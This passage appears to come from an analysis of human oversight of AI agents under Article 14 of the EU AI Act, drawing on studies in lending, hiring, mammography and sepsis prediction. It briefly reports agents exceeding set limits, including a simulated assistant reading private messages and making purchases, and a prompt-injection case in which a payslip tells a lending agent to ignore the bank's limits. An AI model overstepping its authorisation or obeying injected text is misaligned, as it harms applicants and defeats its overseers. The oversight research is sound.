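| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and contacts are allowed | Never send out unpublished work | No loans above €20,000 |
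| Considerations | Values, duties and norms to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | The duty to mentor students | An irregular income is not in itself a sign of risk |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand over to a person | A third refusal to the same student | A rise in withdrawals within any group of applicants |

Baum and colleagues include the considerations because fixed rules have too many exceptions to list. For example, the secretary agent may normally decline interview requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is an old research partner of the principal. The bank's credit-scoring system has no equivalent, since it can apply a threshold of 600 without being able to weigh one reason against another.

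Much of the content comes from the principal's roles. As a supervisor she has duties to her students, and as an employee she has to keep certain work confidential, whether or not she writes this down. These unwritten duties give her a starting point, but she may not notice that she has left one out until the agent neglects it.

The agenda affects the agent only if developers implement it technically. They can train a model to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build restrictions into the agent, or surround the agent with barriers such as monitors and limits on network access. Baum and colleagues regard an agenda without any such mechanism as a mere statement of intent.

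The principal then repeats a cycle of three phases. In the specification phase she writes the agenda, perhaps after trying out a draft on a simulated inbox. In the runtime phase the agent works under it. In the inspection phase she looks for patterns across many actions and revises the agenda. At the end of the first week, she might notice the refused students and add that requests for supervision take priority over routine meetings. She can inspect single actions the agent flags, each day's work, or longer periods. People affected by the agent can also raise objections she hasn't considered.

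### How the account compares with Article 14(4)

Baum and colleagues derive three requirements for the technology from this cycle and match them to the abilities that Article 14(4) lists:

| Requirement | What it means | Ability in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | A person can compare the agent's actions over time with the agenda | (a) Understand the system and monitor its operation |
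| Articulability | The agenda can express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules | (c) Interpret the output correctly |
| Modifiability, together with outside barriers | Changes to the agenda reach the agent quickly and reliably, and the barriers can call in a person | (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output; (e) intervene or stop the system |

The secretary agent is probably not a high-risk system, so the lending agent is a better test of these matches.

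Inspectability fits the monitoring part of point (a) well. The "unexpected performance" that overseers must be able to detect may appear only as a pattern across hundreds of an agent's actions. If the bank records the reason for each document request and can group the requests by type of applicant, the risk manager can find out why people with irregular incomes are withdrawing. But point (a) also requires overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do. Records of past actions don't show how the agent would handle situations it hasn't encountered, so the bank also needs the provider's information and test results.

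Articulability matches point (c) much less closely, because it concerns what the principal tells the agent, while point (c) concerns the system's output. A loan officer can compare a refusal with a written agenda, but to interpret the refusal correctly she also needs to know why the agent refused. If the agent's stated reason is not the one that determined its decision, she cannot learn this from the agenda, however well written it is. Baum and colleagues claim only that articulability facilitates the ability in point (c), which is a fair description.

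Modifiability alone does not satisfy point (d), because changing the agenda, like changing the threshold, helps only later applicants, and somebody still has to reverse the wrong refusals. Baum and colleagues recognise this, since they match points (d) and (e) to modifiability combined with barriers that can halt the agent or hand a case to a person. Those barriers help people to override and stop the system only if someone is available during use.

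The comparison omits point (b), on awareness of automation bias. This gap is significant because the principal inspects the agent partly by reading its justifications for its own choices. If she relies on them too readily, she may miss the pattern that inspection should reveal.

The account fits the runtime reading, not the broad one, though it places more of the oversight before the agent acts. If the bank's risk committee wrote an excellent agenda but never looked at the results, it would complete only one phase of the cycle. Inspection takes place during the period of use, and escalation triggers bring people back while the agent is working. In a simple example, after Claude Code's automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

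The triggers also have to catch problems nobody has foreseen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about emergency shutdowns, which depend on someone specifying in advance which events should set them off. The bank would have a trigger for withdrawn applications only if someone had realised that applicants might give up. A broader trigger, such as a large change in how any group's applications end, would catch more problems but cause more false alarms. *Regulating AI Agents* raises a similar doubt about fundamental rights impact assessments, which deployers carry out once or periodically, while an agent's behaviour may change regularly.

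Baum and colleagues think that writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, and that the provider would have to supply an agent that can follow an agenda. They leave open whether a deployer that writes an agenda makes a substantial modification and so becomes a provider itself.

### Three objections and the limits of the account

Agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions may create only an illusion of control. A bank could produce all these documents without changing how the agent treats applicants. Baum and colleagues accept that their account cannot prevent this, but they argue that it makes the illusion easier to identify. An agenda without reasons, or an inspection that never looks beyond single actions, would be a sign that the bank was complying only on paper, and the principal would remain answerable in any case. This reply is useful to an inspector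 who can read the bank's files, but an applicant who has been refused cannot see them.

An experiment suggests that the principal herself may not notice the illusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 actions over a day, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model passed on to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

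Participants who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who relied on the model's selection. The difference between the rule and model groups was not statistically reliable. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. All three groups nevertheless felt about equally in control.

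Yan's participants had no real money or messages at stake, and they set broad rules before they had seen the assistant work. They also could not inspect the results and improve their rules, so the experiment does not test the whole cycle Baum and colleagues propose. But it does show a weakness in escalation, which gives no protection if the person asked simply approves the request.

Another objection concerns moral luck, the idea that how we judge people can depend on things outside their control. Suppose two principals write equally careful agendas, and only one of them meets a case that neither foresaw. Her agenda could easily be judged inadequate afterwards, even though she was only unlucky. Baum and colleagues reply that both principals are answerable for what their agents do, whichever cases come up. Bad luck can give one of them more to explain, but it does not by itself make her blameworthy.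 They acknowledge that their account changes where moral luck arises but does not remove it.

The cycle is also a lot of work for the principal. If the bank's risk manager reads the full record of one application in a hundred and spends 15 minutes on each, the reading takes 25 hours a week, before he revises anything. Baum and colleagues agree that a principal without support will fail even if the technology is sound. They call for tools that reduce the work and for organisations to treat the necessary time as non-negotiable. Their proposal therefore depends on support that a bank under pressure to cut costs may not provide.

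Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to a single human principal. They say it needs more work before it can cover several people who share oversight, or a principal that is an institution. This is another problem for the bank, where a committee would probably write the agenda, a risk manager would inspect the results and loan officers would take the cases that the agent hands over. The cycle could include all of these people, but the account does not yet explain how they would share responsibility.

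### Who answers for harm

An AI agent can do harm that nobody could have foreseen, even when its principal was careful. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal still owes the affected people an explanation when they ask for one, even though nobody may seem responsible, since she was not at fault and an agent cannot take responsibility. They call this duty *strict moral answerability*, a concept that one of them, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. It is strict because it applies even if the principal did nothing wrong, much as strict liability in law does not depend on intention or negligence.

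When a neglected student demands an explanation, the principal may be able to justify what happened, for example by showing that the agent was right to put an urgent deadline first. She may instead have an excuse, if the agenda had a gap that she could not reasonably have known about. If she has neither a justification nor an excuse, she may deserve blame. She owes the student an answer even if the records do not show why the agent refused the meetings, though she may then have only an apology to offer.

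The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that people have opportunities before the event as well as at the time. The principal could not have stopped a particular message that she had no reason to expect, but she could have taken precautions against that type of harm each time she wrote or revised the agenda. This is a good reason to demand an explanation from her but a poor reason to punish her, and Baum and colleagues do not use it to justify punishment.

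More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. If the lending agent ignores a clear instruction not to treat irregular incomes as a risk, the software company must answer for a product that did not follow its agenda, and the person at the bank who chose to use the agent must also answer to the applicant. In the authors' view, neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

Whether someone receives compensation as well as an explanation depends on the law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for the security and privacy risks of the agents they deploy. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, makes producers liable for damage from defective software even if they were not at fault. It covers only injury, damage to property and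 loss of data, so it would not help someone who has only missed out on a loan.

### Evidence for each action

Some people think oversight of agents has to work at the level of individual actions. Henri Sirkkavaara defends this view in *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, where he also promotes software for the purpose. In the example discussed there, an agent has permission to read, export and delete data. Each action can pass a safety test before launch, but together they could amount to stealing the data and destroying the original. On this view, the system must record whether it permits each consequential action, refuses it or sends it to a person, and why. It must also keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

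The risk of attack is one of the best arguments for such checks. An applicant could hide an instruction in the text of a payslip, telling the lending agent to ignore the bank's limits. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that measures fixed at the design stage cannot anticipate such inputs, because they arrive only while the agent is working. The lending agent processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action that affects people. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Spain's data protection authority advises that an agent should not do all three without human oversight.

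Remy Wehrung, another participant in the forum discussion, replies that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Wehrung argues that an organisation should have to justify the authority it delegates as well as record what the agent does with it. Sirkkavaara agrees, but says that nobody outside the organisation can check that justification without evidence of the agent's actions.

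This demand goes beyond the text of Article 14, which does not mention a recorded decision for each action. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log relevant events automatically, but not to record a reason for everything an agent does. A post on a Commission forum also has no official standing.

Sirkkavaara wants software to assess every action and people to see only the riskiest or most uncertain ones, much as banks check card payments for fraud, so the proposal does not amount to the output-by-output reading either. If the software sent an officer one in a thousand of the lending agent's 300,000 weekly steps, and she spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 50 hours a week. Anthropic, which sells agents, opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, because it thinks they would slow users down without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with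 dangerous commands supports that view, but it is not evidence against keeping records.

Checks on single actions would also miss the applicants who give up. A request for one more document carries almost no risk, so the software would permit it every time. To notice the problem, someone has to look at what happens to people with irregular incomes across many applications, as in the inspection phase of Baum and colleagues' cycle. Inspection depends on detailed records, so the bank would need both. It is less clear how much of this evidence an authority could demand under Article 14.

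### Whether to use such agents yet

Agents have repeatedly exceeded the limits people set for them. Baum and colleagues conclude that present systems do not seem to meet their three requirements in any demanding sense. They argue that if high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively without anticipatory oversight, organisations should postpone deploying them until the technology improves rather than settle for weaker requirements.

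This is a moral conclusion, and it leaves open whether a bank that went ahead would also violate Article 14. Under the proportionality test in Article 14(3), the answer could depend on the agent. A lending agent limited to recommending loans of up to €500 would be easier to defend than one that decided on mortgages.

More cautiously, the bank could let the agent collect documents and have loan officers make the decisions. The officers could then correct a wrong recommendation before it reached the applicant. Unless the bank also counted withdrawals, though, they would not know about applicants who gave up because the agent kept asking for more documents.

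## How well advance settings and case-by-case review work in practice

The output-by-output reading of Article 14 assumes that reviewers, such as loan officers, usually notice when a recommendation is wrong, because they can't correct it otherwise. The broad reading assumes that a carefully chosen setting keeps working without anyone monitoring it, and the runtime reading assumes that people who monitor a system notice its faults in time. Studies in lending, hiring and medicine test parts of these assumptions.

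### Professionals reviewing discriminatory advice

The study closest to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to lend to or hire.

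The applicants were 528 members of the public who had completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they borrowed 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy in lending from 91.7% to 84.5%.

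Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, showed them how it had graded each characteristic, and left them free to reject any recommendation. These professionals nominally had several of the abilities that Article 14(4) lists.

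The professionals nevertheless followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants.

This happened even though participants followed the advice only loosely. When the AI gave one applicant a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those with AI earned no more than those without.

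In the earlier calculation for the bank's middle band, no review was worth its cost if reviewers prevented only one error in eighty. The professionals in this experiment did worse, because most of them lost money when they departed from the advice. But they saw only the characteristics the AI had already graded. A loan officer who can phone an applicant about a strange debt can get information the system lacks, and might do better.

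Review may still reduce discrimination. The professionals in the experiment followed the generic AI so loosely that their choices probably favoured men less than its rankings did. The size of that benefit is unknown because no group let the AI decide alone. The stakes were also low, at a few euros per person.

Choosing a fair AI reduced discrimination against women more than warning the reviewers did. A risk committee that approved the fair AI for its bank would have prevented this discrimination, which supports taking deployment approval seriously. Approval would not have removed the bias by nationality, because German and Italian reviewers still preferred applicants from their own country when they used the fair AI.

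In follow-up interviews, 13 participants explained how they made such decisions. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends that organisations monitor the joint results of people and AI and give decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. At the bank, the risk manager would do this, since no loan officer sees enough cases.

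### Too much reliance and too little

Other reviewers go along with an AI more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. When a simulated AI made racially biased recommendations, the participants' choices reflected its bias. Participants had little reason to overrule the AI when choosing among equally qualified candidates, so the experiment may overstate how far people follow bad advice when the evidence contradicts it.

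Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person helped most where people were already better than the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the average may now be less favourable to human review.

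Oversight can still be useful when a person and a system together do not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. Gaube and colleagues call outperforming both "synergy" and treat it as the most demanding of three ways in which oversight can be effective. The other two are taking over when a system fails and detecting its errors. A duty manager who stops the credit-scoring system after a data feed breaks has reduced harm, even if she judges borrowers less accurately than the system does.

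Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it does not mention the opposite tendency, relying too little on the system. Awareness alone may not improve their decisions. Suppose the bank's system recommends a decision in each of the week's 1,800 middle-band cases and is wrong in 450 of them. The loan officers override 20% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, so they correct 90 errors and introduce 135. After a course on automation bias, they trust the system less and override it twice as often. They now correct 180 errors and introduce 270, which doubles the net increase in errors from 45 a week to 90. In this example, overrides reduce the number of errors only if the officers override wrong recommendations at more than three times the rate of right ones.

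In their 2025 legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a duty of awareness would be hard to enforce. They ask whether the Act should instead regulate the risk of over-reliance directly, and propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on how people use AI.

### A preset score in breast cancer screening

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides the best evidence in favour of advance settings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

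Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an analysis of the first 80,000 women. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists were instructed to recall women for further tests if their examinations were in the highest-risk 1%, unless the result was an obvious false positive. They could see every score, and for scores of 8 or more the software also marked suspicious areas on the image.

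The preset score thus decided how much human attention an examination received, but a radiologist still read every image and made the final decision. The interim results for the AI group show how unevenly the cancers were spread:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
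| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which received the standard double reading.

In this interim analysis, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. In the full trial, Gommers and colleagues found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 with standard screening. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance.

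The value of a human review therefore depends heavily on which cases the threshold selects for it. Lång and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 additional readings. Reserving the second reader for the riskiest 7% of examinations avoids most of those readings. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of this rule from the effect of the scores and marks shown to radiologists, which may account for much of the improvement in detection.

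The radiologists also used their own judgement on the examinations the software flagged. In the interim analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of the women concerned, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatically recalling all 490 would have brought another 301 women back for tests and raised total recalls by 35%.

Lång and colleagues tried to use the AI's influence on radiologists. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. The rate of false positives stayed the same, so the researchers saw no sign of harmful automation bias. But they warn that over-reliance could grow if radiologists come to regard the system as safe.

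The researchers also tracked the recall rate throughout the trial, because a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. They had planned a safety analysis and could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only about three cancers per 1,000 women, but it found 6.1. Because the trial combined an advance setting with individual review and monitoring, it provides no evidence that a setting can work without the other two.

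Other hospitals may get different results, because one centre read all the trial's images, using one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced. A software update can also change the effect of a setting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the newer one to 93.5%. A hospital that installed the update and kept its rule would send more of these cancers to two readers. That is an improvement, but another update could send fewer under the same rule.

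### A preset alert for sepsis

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, an American health-records software company, introduced a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a preset threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of these patients had sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

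The model was too poor at separating patients with the condition from those without it for a better threshold to fix. Researchers often measure this separation as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. At 0.63, lowering the threshold finds more patients only by producing many more false alerts.

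University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was less useful to hospitals and patients. A hospital that approved the model based on Epic's figures would not have known this unless it had asked how Epic defined sepsis or had tested the model itself.

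Doctors and nurses continued to look after the patients the model missed, and often treated sepsis without an alert. The model added little to their work, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. If a system like this had decided on treatment by itself, the 67% of sepsis cases it missed would have gone untreated.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It separated patients with and without sepsis much better than the first version, with results between 0.82 and 0.92, and beat it at every site.

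The threshold needed to detect 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis varied widely, however. It was 14 at the Michigan hospital and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation and left each health system to choose its own threshold after local tests. With the models in Wong and colleagues' study, a threshold of 25 would have detected fewer than 60% of the cases in Michigan. It would have detected more than 60% at Emory, but with more false alerts.

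Wong and colleagues' 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new model gives no reliable score that early if a blood count is missing. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there. Most alerts were still false at every site, and the study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

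According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a later meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's tools, which put the sepsis model at 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but it does not help patients at hospitals that still use the old one. Publishing evidence against a setting does not ensure that each hospital using it will review it.

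### Whether an advance signature can make a bad system look safe

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. If people cannot do the job a rule gives them, the rule does not make the system safer. But it still reassures the public, and it lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, then blame the overseer for the system's errors.

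Green was mainly concerned with people who supervise an algorithm's decisions, but the argument applies at least as well to approval given in advance. A loan officer's careless approval makes one refusal look considered, while a risk committee's does so for 10,000 decisions a week, including decisions about people who have not yet applied. The committee can also truthfully report that competent people studied the system, as many hospitals presumably could when they adopted the first sepsis model.

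Unlike a loan officer, a committee can refuse to use the system at all and has time to ask for evidence. In the lending experiment, a committee that compared the two AI versions and chose the fair one would have helped women more than the reviewers did. Green's own remedy relies on decisions of this kind. He proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and to submit the justification to public review.

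His objection therefore applies to any signature given without evidence, whether before or during use. If the bank's committee wants to rely on loan officers to correct the system's errors, it should have results from a test of those officers before it signs. A statement that they have completed their training would not be enough.

### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a difficult choice for an authority that wants such evidence. It can use a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has received suitable training, whether she has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or it can test whether overseers actually detect bad outputs and override them correctly, which takes far more time and expertise.

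The lending experiment shows that human oversight can pass a checklist and still fail to prevent discrimination. The participants were professionals in the relevant fields who knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, saw explanations of its grades and could override it at any time. The AI still led them to discriminate against women.

A reliable test can take hundreds of hours of staff time, even for a simple question. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new screen layout raises the share of planted errors that officers catch from 70% to 80%. It needs about 290 planted errors per layout to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If one file in ten contains an error, officers have to read about 2,900 files per layout. At five minutes per file, reading both sets takes about 480 hours. The result may not hold after the next software update or for newly hired officers.

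Some requirements are hard to test even with a large budget. Langer and colleagues mention fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Both the officer who is supposed to catch unfair refusals and the person who marks her test need to know which definition applies. It is also hard to measure whether an officer is "aware" of her own tendency to trust a machine, because she may describe automation bias perfectly and still accept a wrong score.

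Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why it was the best one possible. They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives no clear answer. It would be safer for the bank to write down in advance what result would count as failure, as the Swedish researchers did when they set a minimum cancer detection rate.

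### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same system under advance limits alone, under monitoring and under full review, a comparison that would help in choosing between the three readings. The lending experiment tested individual review but had no group in which the AI decided alone or in which somebody monitored the overall results. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every image in both groups. The sepsis studies measured how accurate a model was at a given threshold, not what different forms of oversight added.

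The bank could run such a comparison across 60 branches. In 20 of them, the system would decide within fixed limits. In another 20, it would start with the same limits, but a risk manager would watch the results and could change the settings or stop the system. In the last 20, a loan officer would examine every application and score before the decision took effect. The bank would have to assign whole branches rather than individual applicants, because monitoring relies on patterns across many cases. In all three groups, it would need the random sample of loans below the threshold to count the wrongful refusals.

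The length of the trial could determine the result. Suppose a serious data fault, such as the one that lowered the scores of new parents, occurs about once a year. There would then be more than a three-in-four chance that no such fault would occur during a three-month trial. If none occurred, the branches without monitoring would do as well as those with it, at a lower cost, and the bank might wrongly conclude that monitoring was a waste of money.

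The branches with fixed limits would also face legal problems. They would refuse people automatically, so the bank would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR and usually staff to hear objections. From December 2027, these branches might also breach Article 14 of the AI Act if the runtime reading is correct. The bank could avoid both problems by replaying a year of past applications with known faults added. But officers who know that nobody's loan depends on their answer may read less carefully, and the bank would still not know whether most of the people it refused that year would have repaid.
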